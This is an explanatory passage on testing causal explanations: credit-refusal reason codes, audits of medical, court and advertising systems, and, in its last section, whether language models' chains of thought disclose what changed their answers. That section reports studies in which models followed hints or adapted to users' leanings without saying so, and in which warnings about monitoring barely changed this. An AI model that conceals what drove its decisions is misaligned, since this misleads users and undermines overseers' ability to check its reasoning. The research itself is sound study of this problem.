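The random references used as much of their card limits as the applicant did, but only about half had missed a payment. The similar references had all missed payments, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

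The second-largest contribution with random references is the age of the applicant's credit history. A lender could put "length of credit history" on the notice of someone whose oldest account is more than 24 years old, when the references' oldest accounts averaged less than seven years. The applicant would surely think the history was too short. But the researchers had designed the simulation so that heavy borrowers with newer files were less risky, and the attribution correctly reflected that. Regulation B doesn't require a notice to state the direction, so this notice could be accurate and still mislead the applicant.

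The rules let a lender choose between references, so in principle it could try several and keep the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons. An auditor should ask the lender to choose its reference in advance and show how often another reasonable choice would change the reasons.

### Testing the tools that lenders can buy

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab on what they believed was the only independent public evaluation of commercial explanation tools for lending. The seven participating companies were Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five supplied reasons for refusals, a sixth joined only a later task, and the researchers added four open-source tools. The published results don't identify which company made each tool, so they can help a lender learn which methods work but not which product to buy.

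The researchers trained four models to predict default, using credit bureau records of just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features, while a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network used 652. For each of 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default exceeded 10%, each of the nine tools had to identify the four features that did most to cause the refusal. Six tools used SHAP, and the other three used LIME, which fits a simple stand-in model to the original model's outputs for cases similar to the applicant's.

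The correct reasons for each refusal were unknown, so the researchers devised two tests. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If the model would approve that neighbour, some other feature must have contributed to the refusal. In the change test, they improved the four named features and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests with four randomly chosen features for comparison.

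| Model and tools | Neighbours approved (low is good) | Change in predicted risk | Applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models: LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models: random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression: SHAP, largest positive values | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression: LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
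| Logistic regression: random features | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, the four tools that picked the features with the largest positive SHAP values did well on both tests. They also beat a harder comparison, in which the researchers replaced each named feature with the one most closely correlated with it. LIME was barely better than chance. On the logistic regression, SHAP did best on the neighbour test and LIME did best on the change test.

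The other two SHAP tools ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values. With these tools, the complex models would have approved between 15% and 24% of the neighbours. A tool that ignores the sign of a SHAP value can list something that helped the applicant, such as a long record of on-time payments, as a reason for the refusal. This is an easy coding mistake to make, and auditors can readily check for it.

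A tool could pass the neighbour test by naming a feature that the model never uses. If that feature is strongly correlated with the ones the model does use, most neighbours who share it will also be poor risks, and the model will refuse them too. The change test would catch this, since changing an unused feature has no effect on the output. The best tools passed both tests, which is fairly good evidence that they found features the models relied on. However, the credit bureau had insisted on hiding the names of many features, so the companies didn't know what those features were. The study therefore couldn't test the step from features to reason codes, and applicants see only the codes.

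#### Where the tools agreed

Pairs of the four best tools shared an average of 2.4 out of four features for the logistic regression, but only 1.8 for the complex models. Two LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3. Blattner and Spiess argue that much of the disagreement between good tools is superficial, because one may name mortgage payments over 30 days late and another those over 60 days late. When they sorted the features into 14 broad categories, agreement between the best tools on the complex models rose to 2.25.

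Some of that increase is automatic, since any two lists overlap more when there are fewer categories to choose from. The same sorting raised agreement between the LIME tools from 0.3 to 1.5, although they had done little better than chance on these models. A better argument is that when two of the best tools named different features, the features were often related. On a scale from 0 to 100, the features they named had an average correlation of 45, compared with 17 for randomly chosen pairs.

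The researchers also applied the same SHAP tools to different models. The reasons for the boosted-tree model and the large neural network overlapped by only 30%, although the models were almost equally accurate. Two lenders could therefore refuse an applicant based on the same credit report and give mostly different lists of reasons, and both lists could be right. An applicant can't reliably learn from one notice which of their habits lenders in general dislike.

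### Stability when the lender retrains

Lenders retrain their models from time to time, and training involves some random choices. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, measured the effect of those choices by training 100 boosted-tree models with identical settings but different random seeds, using data on 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan in 2005. The models were almost equally good at telling defaulters from other customers. For each model, they ranked 79 features by the total size of their SHAP values across all accounts.

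The top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed between models. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. In the middle, one indicator of repayment status in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Overall agreement was 0.98 on a scale where 1 means all the rankings are identical. This overstates the agreement, because some features indicated very rare events, such as a payment eight months late, and ranked at or near the bottom in nearly every model.

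Lin and Wang ranked features for the whole population, so their study doesn't directly show how often an individual's reasons would change. But an applicant's third or fourth reason may well come from the middle of the ranking, where the order is unstable. Retraining the model could then replace that reason with another even if nothing about the applicant had changed.

Grouping related features probably helps keep the reasons consistent between models. Lin and Wang split each month's repayment status into a separate feature for every possible value, so small differences between models could shift importance from one feature to another. Sudjianto and Burakov used six broad groups and found that the leading reason stayed the same for at least 94% of applicants when they changed the boosting software. Their test was easier in some ways, because they used simulated data and models of the same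 general type. A lender that retrains every few months could run the same check by explaining a sample of old refusals with the new model and counting how many leading reasons change.

### A true reason is not always useful advice

Someone who reads "heavy use of available credit" on a refusal notice may take it to mean that heavy use lowered their score, that it makes them a worse risk, or that paying down their cards would get them approved. The lender only has to be right about the first.

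How much a fact adds to the evidence of default depends on what the lender already knows. Someone who has missed several payments is probably short of money, so learning that their cards are near their limits adds little. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, revolving-credit features accounted for an average of 0.42 of the gap in log odds between refused applicants and people who narrowly passed. Once the rest of the record was known, these features added only 0.19 to the evidence that the refused applicants would default. Both figures are correct because they come from different comparisons, but anyone who reads the first as a measure of real risk would overestimate the importance of card borrowing.

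The third reading is the least reliable. Even with the best tools, improving all four named features got only 13% of applicants past the complex models' threshold. Changing four features rarely makes enough difference in a model with 652, and some applicants were far from passing to begin with. Blattner and Spiess therefore separately asked the companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, and gave them figures on how much each feature usually changes in that time.

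| Model | Average number of changes suggested | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes larger than any seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool's suggestions got 98% of applicants approved by the boosted-tree model, but they averaged 235 changes per applicant. For roughly a third of applicants, none of the tool's suggested changes involved the four features it had named as reasons for the refusal. The tools also disagreed much more about which features to change than about the reasons for refusal. For most applicants, two tools' suggested changes had no features in common.

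Even these approval rates describe the effect of editing a credit record, not of an applicant acting on advice. Blattner and Spiess give the example of an applicant who follows advice to pay down credit cards by taking out personal loans. The loan balances grow as the card balances shrink, so the score may rise much less than the tool predicted. To foresee this, the lender would need to know how the applicant's debts affect one another, which is the same kind of causal knowledge the analyst lacked when she told Daniel how large a raise to look for. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to have that knowledge, because it requires them to give reasons for a refusal, not advice.

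## What have audits of medical, court and advertising systems found?

US lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit. Patients, defendants and social media users usually get less explanation, and much of what the public knows about why medical, court and advertising systems produce their outputs comes from outside researchers and journalists. Some of them changed a photograph, a training target or an advert and saw the output change. Others had only a table of past scores and looked for a formula that fitted it.

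### Skin-cancer classifiers

In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that estimate from a photograph whether a mark on the skin, or lesion, is a melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). Two of them, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were phone apps for the general public. DeepDerm was a copy of a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm was an academic model whose later version was approved for use in Europe. The fifth imitated the winner of a 2020 machine-learning competition. All five did poorly on 282 photographs from Stanford's clinics, the only test images that were certain not to have been used to train any of them.

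Heatmaps are the usual way to explain an image classifier, but a heatmap can highlight a mole without showing whether the classifier responded to its colour, its edge or its texture. DeGrave and colleagues instead generated counterfactual images, which are realistic versions of a photograph that get a different answer from the classifier. For each classifier, they trained a network called a generator to redraw photographs so that three things were true:

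- A second network, trained to spot generated images, took the new image for a real photograph.
- The classifier gave the new image the target score.
- The generator could turn the new image back into something close to the original.

An earlier version of this technique compared generated images only with real images that had the target score. If most of those real images contained a ruler, the generator would learn to add rulers, whether or not the classifier responded to them. DeGrave and colleagues compared generated images with real photographs of every score, so adding a ruler no longer made a generated image a better match for the real ones.

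The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one it called malignant. The researchers compared the two versions with each other, not with the original, so any flaw the generator added to every image would appear in both. Two dermatologists recorded the differences they saw, without knowing which version was which or which classifier had labeled them. For each classifier, they studied 92 ordinary photographs and 100 taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

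| Difference between the two versions | Effect on the classifiers | Established sign of melanoma? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | No |
| Hair | Usually more benign on dermatoscope images, sometimes more malignant on ordinary ones | No |
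| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | No |
| Darker surrounding skin (ordinary photographs) | More malignant | No |

The dermatologists noted a darker lesion in most pairs, more often than any other difference. But how often they noted a difference is only a rough guide to how strongly it affected the output, because some differences are easier for a generator to draw or for a dermatologist to see.

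#### Checking the findings without the generator

Most of these differences, such as an irregular pigment pattern, are hard to add to a photograph reliably without changing anything else, but ordinary software can make a photograph pinker. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 real dermatoscope images and ran the classifiers again. Consistent with the dermatologists' notes, DeepDerm gave pinker images more benign scores and Scanoma gave them more malignant ones. The largest change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change the result for the same patient.

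This is good evidence, but it covers only one row of the table. The test changed the images' tint but not their brightness, so it did not check the most worrying finding, that darker surrounding skin moved the output towards malignant. Darker skin in a generated image could represent a darker-skinned patient, dimmer light or a different camera exposure. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may mix these up and that they can't separate them using their images. They find each possibility concerning, partly because camera makers have often tuned colour for light skin.

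The generator could also lead the dermatologists to credit a feature that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose that hair and a coarse skin texture nearly always appear together in the training photographs. An image with only one of them would look fake, so the generator would tend to change both, even if the classifier responded only to texture. The conditional rule for Shapley values has the same weakness, because it also considers only realistic combinations of features. The researchers' changes to the training method reduce this risk but can't remove it as long as the generator has to produce realistic images. They retrained some generators and found the same differences, which suggests the differences weren't due to chance. But each new generator learned from the same photographs and could have repeated the same mistake.

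Photographing the same lesions under several kinds of light would separate the effect of lighting from that of skin tone without a generative model. The study's final version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Its results apply to the classifier versions the researchers had, which did not include the newer commercial version of ModelDerm because its makers declined to supply it.

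#### Eyeliner and collarbones

Google researchers used a similar method on eight prediction tasks with photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. Their generator, StylEx, finds visual attributes and changes them one at a time (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*). It keeps the attributes that change the classifier's output most, and a panel of doctors, social scientists and others interprets them.

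The researchers first tried the method on tasks where they knew some of the right answers, and it passed these tests. For a classifier that detects cataracts, for example, it found the spoke-like marks that cataracts produce. It also found that thicker eyeliner went with a lower predicted level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Women wear more eyeliner than men and tend to have less haemoglobin, so sex is a probable confounder.

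Lang and Cole-Lewis warn that their method does not establish causality, and they are clearly right about the link between eyeliner and blood. But eyeliner can still affect the model's output. If adding it to a photograph lowers the prediction, the classifier is responding to something in the edited pixels. Maria's cash advance likewise affected the output of her lender's model without making anyone default.

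Naming that "something" is harder. For a model that predicts a patient's race from a chest X-ray, one attribute looked to the panel like a lower collarbone. But the apparent position of the collarbones also depends on whether staff take the X-ray from behind a standing patient or from the front of a patient in bed. The researchers checked their records and found that the proportions of the two kinds of X-ray differed by race, in a direction consistent with the attribute. Changing the attribute in the generator may therefore change everything that goes with a patient's position, of which the panel noticed only the collarbone.

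### A hospital score that predicted cost

Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complicated needs and use software scores to choose them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such score at a large academic hospital. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

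Obermeyer and colleagues claimed that the gap came from what the software predicted. Its developers had trained it to predict patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $7,000. Software that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first patient higher. If Black patients more often have trouble getting care, the software will rank them below equally sick white patients, even without using race as an input.

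*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* recounts that the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Lower accuracy for Black patients therefore did not explain the gap, and better cost predictions would not have closed it.

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested their claim by training new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of target must therefore have caused the difference between these two models.

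Few audits have managed to intervene on the training process in this way. One limit is that the researchers trained their own models rather than retraining the company's, although they later worked with the company and found that a target combining health and cost greatly reduced the gap. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also notes that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, and that other hospitals may use such scores differently.

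The experiment also didn't test why Black patients cost less. Unequal access to care is a well-supported explanation, but retraining a model can't confirm it. The better target, a count of recorded chronic conditions, may have some of the same problem, because doctors record conditions only in patients they see. If some patients have trouble getting appointments, the count will also understate how ill they are.

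*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to study how a hospital's choice of risk factors also affects which patients get help. Some inputs, such as the distance to the nearest clinic, could predict spending without predicting illness. Adding them would make the cost predictions more accurate but the choice of patients worse.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, mentioned above, looks for bias before a model is deployed. It proposes a measure called AEquity, based on how easily a model learns each group's labels, and applies it to the same three targets that Obermeyer and colleagues compared: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. It reports that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, were enough to identify the least biased target. A hospital could run such a check with little data, but only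 on targets that someone has thought of and recorded.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a set of scores, sold by Northpointe, that rate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Broward County in Florida used them mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the scores were biased against Black defendants. The article described a statistical test that had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender. According to this test, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score for future crime of any kind, and 77% more likely for violent crime. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

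#### What the 45% means

ProPublica had the COMPAS scores but not the formula, so it couldn't change an input and rerun the software. Instead, it fitted a logistic regression to the records of 6,172 defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* lists the regression's factors as race, sex, age (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the police arrested the person again within two years.

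The 45% figure applies to one reference case, a man between 25 and 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. The regression gives him a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black, which is 45% higher. If he has five prior offences, the same coefficients give 45.5% and 57.3%, a relative difference of 26%.

We can read the race coefficient as an effect of race only if we assume that the regression includes everything else that matters, in the right form. The regression also includes new arrests, which don't belong in a causal account of the score because they happen after COMPAS assigns it. Including them makes sense if the question is instead whether Black and white defendants who went on to behave similarly had received similar scores.

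#### The shape of the age curve

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, object to ProPublica's treatment of age. Northpointe's practitioner guide describes the violence score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, their age at first arrest and three groups of questionnaire answers. Only the two ages can lower the score. A person with no criminal record who is arrested for the first time should therefore have about the lowest possible score for their age, if their other answers are also favourable.

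Rudin and colleagues plotted the lowest scores at each age. These lie on a curve that is steep for young defendants and then flattens, whereas they would lie on a straight line if the guide were literally correct.

| Age | Fall in the raw violence score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to about 22 | 0.205 |
| 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
| 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Over 48 | 0.026 |

ProPublica's age bands are too wide to capture this curve. The median Black defendant in the data was 27 and the median white defendant was 33, according to the 2018 preprint by Rudin, Wang and Coker. The fitted violence score falls by 0.42 points between those ages, but ProPublica put both defendants in the same band. Its regression would therefore attribute some of the effect of age to race.

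The preprint's objection was that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line relationship with age, although a table in the preprint showed the three age bands. The published version corrected this and objected to the bands instead. The correction weakens the objection a little, because three bands can roughly follow a curve, but they still treat defendants aged 27 and 33 as the same age.

#### How much of the race effect is left?

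The age curve shows which way ProPublica's estimate is likely to be wrong, but not by how much. The direct test would rerun the regression with the curve in place of the bands and report the new race coefficient. Rudin and colleagues instead subtracted the age curve from each score and used four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Race might stand in for the questionnaire answers they lacked, including all those about work, education and drug use. If those answers pushed up the scores of Black defendants, adding race should have improved the predictions.

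Adding race improved the predictions of COMPAS scores by only 2% to 3%, and Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But a small improvement in accuracy can correspond to a difference in scores between groups that matters to defendants. If two equally large groups differ by d points, knowing a person's group lowers the average squared error by d²/4. With boosted trees, the typical error for the general score fell from 0.521 to 0.506, so the squared error fell by about 0.015, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.25 points. A defendant under 33 would have to be four or five years older to lower their score by that much. This calculation is rough, since race has more than two categories and the models may not have been the best possible, but it suggests that "weakly" understates the dependence on race.

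The finding about criminal history is also less secure than it first appeared. Rudin and colleagues found only a weak link between the scores and defendants' records, which would be strange for a measure of reoffending risk. Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they repeated the analysis with arrests and saw a somewhat clearer pattern. Northpointe also said the formula in its guide was an informal description that left out transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues point out that Northpointe thus seems to concede that the score may depend nonlinearly on age.

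Other attempts to work out the formula, like ProPublica's, used only some of its inputs. For example, law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin attributed roughly 60% of the violence score to age, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018). If young defendants tend to give riskier answers to the missing questions, the effect of those answers will appear in a fitted formula as an effect of age.

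#### Error rates and later corrections

ProPublica's best-known result doesn't depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of those who were Black and 23% of those who were white. These figures are based on counts, so they hold whatever the formula is, but they don't show that race caused the difference. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The share of people it wrongly flagged was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, because they were younger on average. Age alone could produce such a gap, though a smaller one than COMPAS had.

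Many fairness studies have since used ProPublica's files, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in them. ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off correctly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, so it kept too many reoffenders. This inflates the overall reoffending rate but does not affect the 45% and 23% figures, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

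Not knowing the formula harms the people being scored more directly. The preprint describes Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the error but couldn't show that it had changed his score. Anyone with the software could have checked by correcting the entry and recalculating the score.

### The reasons platforms give their users

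Facebook and TikTok let users ask why they are seeing something. Auditors can test some of these explanations without access to the platforms' software, because they can control what the advertiser or the user does.

For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought Facebook adverts aimed at volunteers who had installed their browser extension, then compared Facebook's explanations with the targeting they had chosen. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When an advert targeted several characteristics, Facebook disclosed at most one of them besides basics such as age and location, and tended to choose the one that most people shared. An advertiser could exploit this by targeting smartphone users with an interest in a particular illness. Facebook might then mention only the smartphone, which would be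 true but would leave out what distinguished those users from everyone else.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated accounts, known as sock puppets, on TikTok and collected the reasons it gave for recommending each video. One account never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account.

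This proves the explanation wrong, because an event that never happened can't have caused a recommendation. Mousavi and colleagues didn't need to know anything about TikTok's algorithm to show this. But an explanation isn't necessarily right just because the fact it cites is true. TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, and a video can be popular there without that having affected the recommendation. To test whether it did, an auditor would have to change the video's popularity or the account's country and see whether the recommendation changed.

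#### Changing an account's history

Sock puppets are better suited to testing how a feed responds to behaviour. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) describes 323 experiments with accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. Each account first watched videos that favoured one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts viewed about 394,000 videos between the end of April and November 2024. Accounts that started with Republican videos got about 12% more recommendations that matched their side than those that started with Democratic videos.

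The researchers chose each account's starting videos, so the different starts did cause the different feeds. The reason TikTok's response was lopsided is less certain. Its algorithm might favour one side's videos, or those videos might hold people's attention better. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for likes, views, shares and similar measures. Like ProPublica's regression, that adjustment depends on having measured everything relevant, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment itself.

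Users also have their own causal theories about the feed, for example that pressing "Not interested" does little to stop unwanted videos. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tests how much users control what they see by changing an account's signals in TikTok's mobile app and observing how its feed changes. Earlier experiments mostly used the website. Results from such audits often hold only for a short time because platforms change their software and the supply of videos changes daily, so an auditor has to repeat the experiment to find out whether a control currently works.

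### Who is shown which advert

An advertiser's targeting explains only part of why someone saw an advert. It determines who is eligible, and the platform then chooses among those people, partly by predicting who will respond.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) studied this second step in *Discrimination through Optimization*. They ran sets of Facebook adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varied only the content. The adverts in a set faced the same pool of users and competing advertisers, so any consistent difference in who saw them must come from how Facebook handled the content. Some adverts for bodybuilding reached audiences that were over 80% male, and some for cosmetics reached audiences over 90% female.

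The researchers found similar differences for job adverts. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Facebook doesn't report the race of an advert's audience, so the researchers used public voter records to build audiences in which Black and white people lived in different areas. They could then estimate the racial makeup of each advert's audience from Facebook's reports by area. They repeated these runs with the areas swapped so that they wouldn't mistake a difference between places for a difference between races.

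The researchers tested whether users had caused the skew themselves, with men clicking on the bodybuilding adverts and Facebook then showing those adverts to more men. They made the pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank image but software could still read it. Facebook delivered these adverts to much the same audiences as the visible ones, so its software must have analysed the pictures and used the results to decide who saw the adverts.

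If far more men than women are qualified for lumber work, a platform could still argue that it was only finding suitable candidates. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) therefore compared jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. For example, they advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more are women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart one. They found no such difference for this pair on LinkedIn, which shows that a platform can deliver job adverts without this skew.

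These experiments show that the cause lies in the platform's delivery system, but not in which part of it. Facebook may have learned from past clicks, from the existing workforce's interests or from something else that correlates with sex. Finding out would require access to the system. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to build a system that narrows the gap between the people eligible to see a housing advert and those who see it. A regulator can require and check a change like that without knowing which part of the software produced the gap.

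### Changing something or fitting a formula

The strength of the evidence in these cases depends mostly on what the researchers were able to change.

| Causal claim | What the researchers changed | What they had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Tint affects skin-cancer classifiers | The colour of real photographs | Very little |
| Darker surrounding skin affects them | Generated images | Whether skin tone, lighting or something else mattered |
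| Predicting cost caused the racial gap in a health score | The training target | Why Black patients cost less |
| Race raises COMPAS scores | Nothing | The effect of race, from a regression |
| COMPAS depends on age through a curve | Nothing | The curve, from the lowest scores |
| TikTok gives users false reasons | The behaviour of its accounts | Very little |
| Facebook delivers adverts according to their content | The advert, with the same audience | Which part of the system was responsible |

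Both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied only on how well models fit the records, and more records of the same kind would not settle it. Anyone with access to the software could easily answer the question about age by scoring the same questionnaire repeatedly with different ages and plotting the results. Northpointe says every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the scoring process, so a court system could presumably run this test.

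Even then, the question about race would remain, because Northpointe's published formula has no entry for race that an analyst could change. If race affects the score, it does so through things like arrests, work and the answer to a question about how hard it is to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. To estimate that effect, an analyst would need a causal model of how race influences each of these in Broward County, and would have to decide which of these routes count as bias.

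## Do a language model's stated reasons name what moved its decision?

The reasons on a credit notice come from separate software that analyses the lender's model, but a language model can write reasons for its own output. If an employer asks it to choose between two applicants, Amara and Ben, it may pick Ben and explain that Amara has no management experience. That explanation is a claim about what caused the choice, so we can test it like any other causal claim.

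A language model can write its reasons before or after its answer. Reasoning that comes first, known as a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model writes one short piece of text at a time, basing each piece on everything before it. Developers train many recent models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. An explanation written afterwards can't have affected the answer, and its description of the cause may not match the computation that produced the answer.

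To test a stated reason, we change one factor, run the model again, and check whether the decision changes and whether the reason mentions the factor.

| | The reason mentions the factor | The reason leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the factor changes the decision | The reason may be accurate | Omitted cause |
| Changing the factor changes nothing | Named factor that made no difference | No problem |

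Suppose a language model rejects Amara's job application and says she lacks management experience. If it accepts her once we change her name to Emily, its explanation omitted a cause. If it still rejects her after we add five years of management experience to her CV, the factor it named made no difference, and she could waste years acting on the advice.

It is easier to prove that a model's explanation left out a cause than that its stated reason was false. If the stated reason for rejecting Amara is her lack of experience, but the model also requires a degree she doesn't have, adding the experience wouldn't get her the job, even though her lack of experience was a true but incomplete reason.

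### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever answer they gave, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

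In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether reasoning models disclose what changed their answers by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a statement that the answer is C. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

Both experiments put the hint in the prompt. A deployed model often gets its information by looking things up, as a hiring assistant would when it opens an applicant's file. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of the information matters. They asked 15 open-weight models for views on questions such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. Each model also received information about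 the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a lookup. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as e-mails, from which the model had to infer the leaning.

They then measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. This is stricter than asking whether the reasoning mentions the user's leaning at all. The share of all cases in which the model adapted without recording it is

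unrecorded adoption = F × (1 − R)

where F is how often the answer matches the user's leaning and R is how often the reasoning records the decision when it does. If half of the answers match and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a lookup than when it came from a message, even though the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the leaning. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and lookups by at most 7 points.

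An answer can match a user's leaning by coincidence, especially when there are only two sides. Gema and colleagues made this less likely by keeping only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the information, but this doesn't prove that the information caused each match. The comparison between messages and lookups is more reliable because the same words produced different records.

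### Supplying the missing fact

When a model says it rejected a candidate because information was missing, a tester can add that information and check whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using trivia questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. One question asked Llama-3.1-8B which of two films had the director who died later. The model ruled out a different film, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. The added sentence was false, but the model's stated objection was only that the information was missing.

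Some stated reasons could be shown to be false without an experiment, just by checking the profile. In about 32% of rejections where the stated reason was a specific gap, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

For the main experiment, Rastogi also added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the rejected candidate's profile, since any edit might attract the model's attention. He then added the same two sentences to the profile of another candidate that also lacked the fact but that the model hadn't mentioned. If the model really prefers candidates with that fact, adding it should help this candidate too.

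The table compares pairs of edits. "25 to 7" means that in 25 cases only the edit named first made the model choose the edited candidate, and in 7 cases only the other edit did. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, here 3.57. The four results in bold remained statistically significant after correction for 12 tests.

| Comparison | Qwen, Llama and Mistral, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | Qwen, Llama and Mistral, six candidates |
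|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected candidate | **25 to 7** | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to the unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | **22 to 5** |
| Missing fact, added to the rejected or the unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 | 15 to 18 | **51 to 25** |
| Irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected or the unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | **36 to 9** |

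The odds ratio of 3.57 is good evidence that the missing fact sometimes mattered, and the result holds when any one of the three models is left out. But it didn't clearly replicate in three other models, which gave an odds ratio of 1.67 that could easily be due to chance. Those three were all built on Qwen designs, so they were hardly an independent check. The effect also weakened when Rastogi looked only at the one-third of cases in which the two added sentences were most alike in fluency.

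The ratio is also a poor measure of how often the fact mattered. The 25 cases come from about 380 rejections, so for most rejections, supplying the missing fact had no more effect than supplying an irrelevant one. Some of those candidates may have had other drawbacks, like Amara's missing degree.

In the clearest result in the table, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to one of six candidates. The model switched to that candidate far more often when it was the rejected candidate than when it was the unmentioned one. The rejected candidate was probably the runner-up, so a small disturbance could put it ahead. A tester who only added the missing fact and counted the switches would have attributed some switches to that fact that any sentence could have caused.

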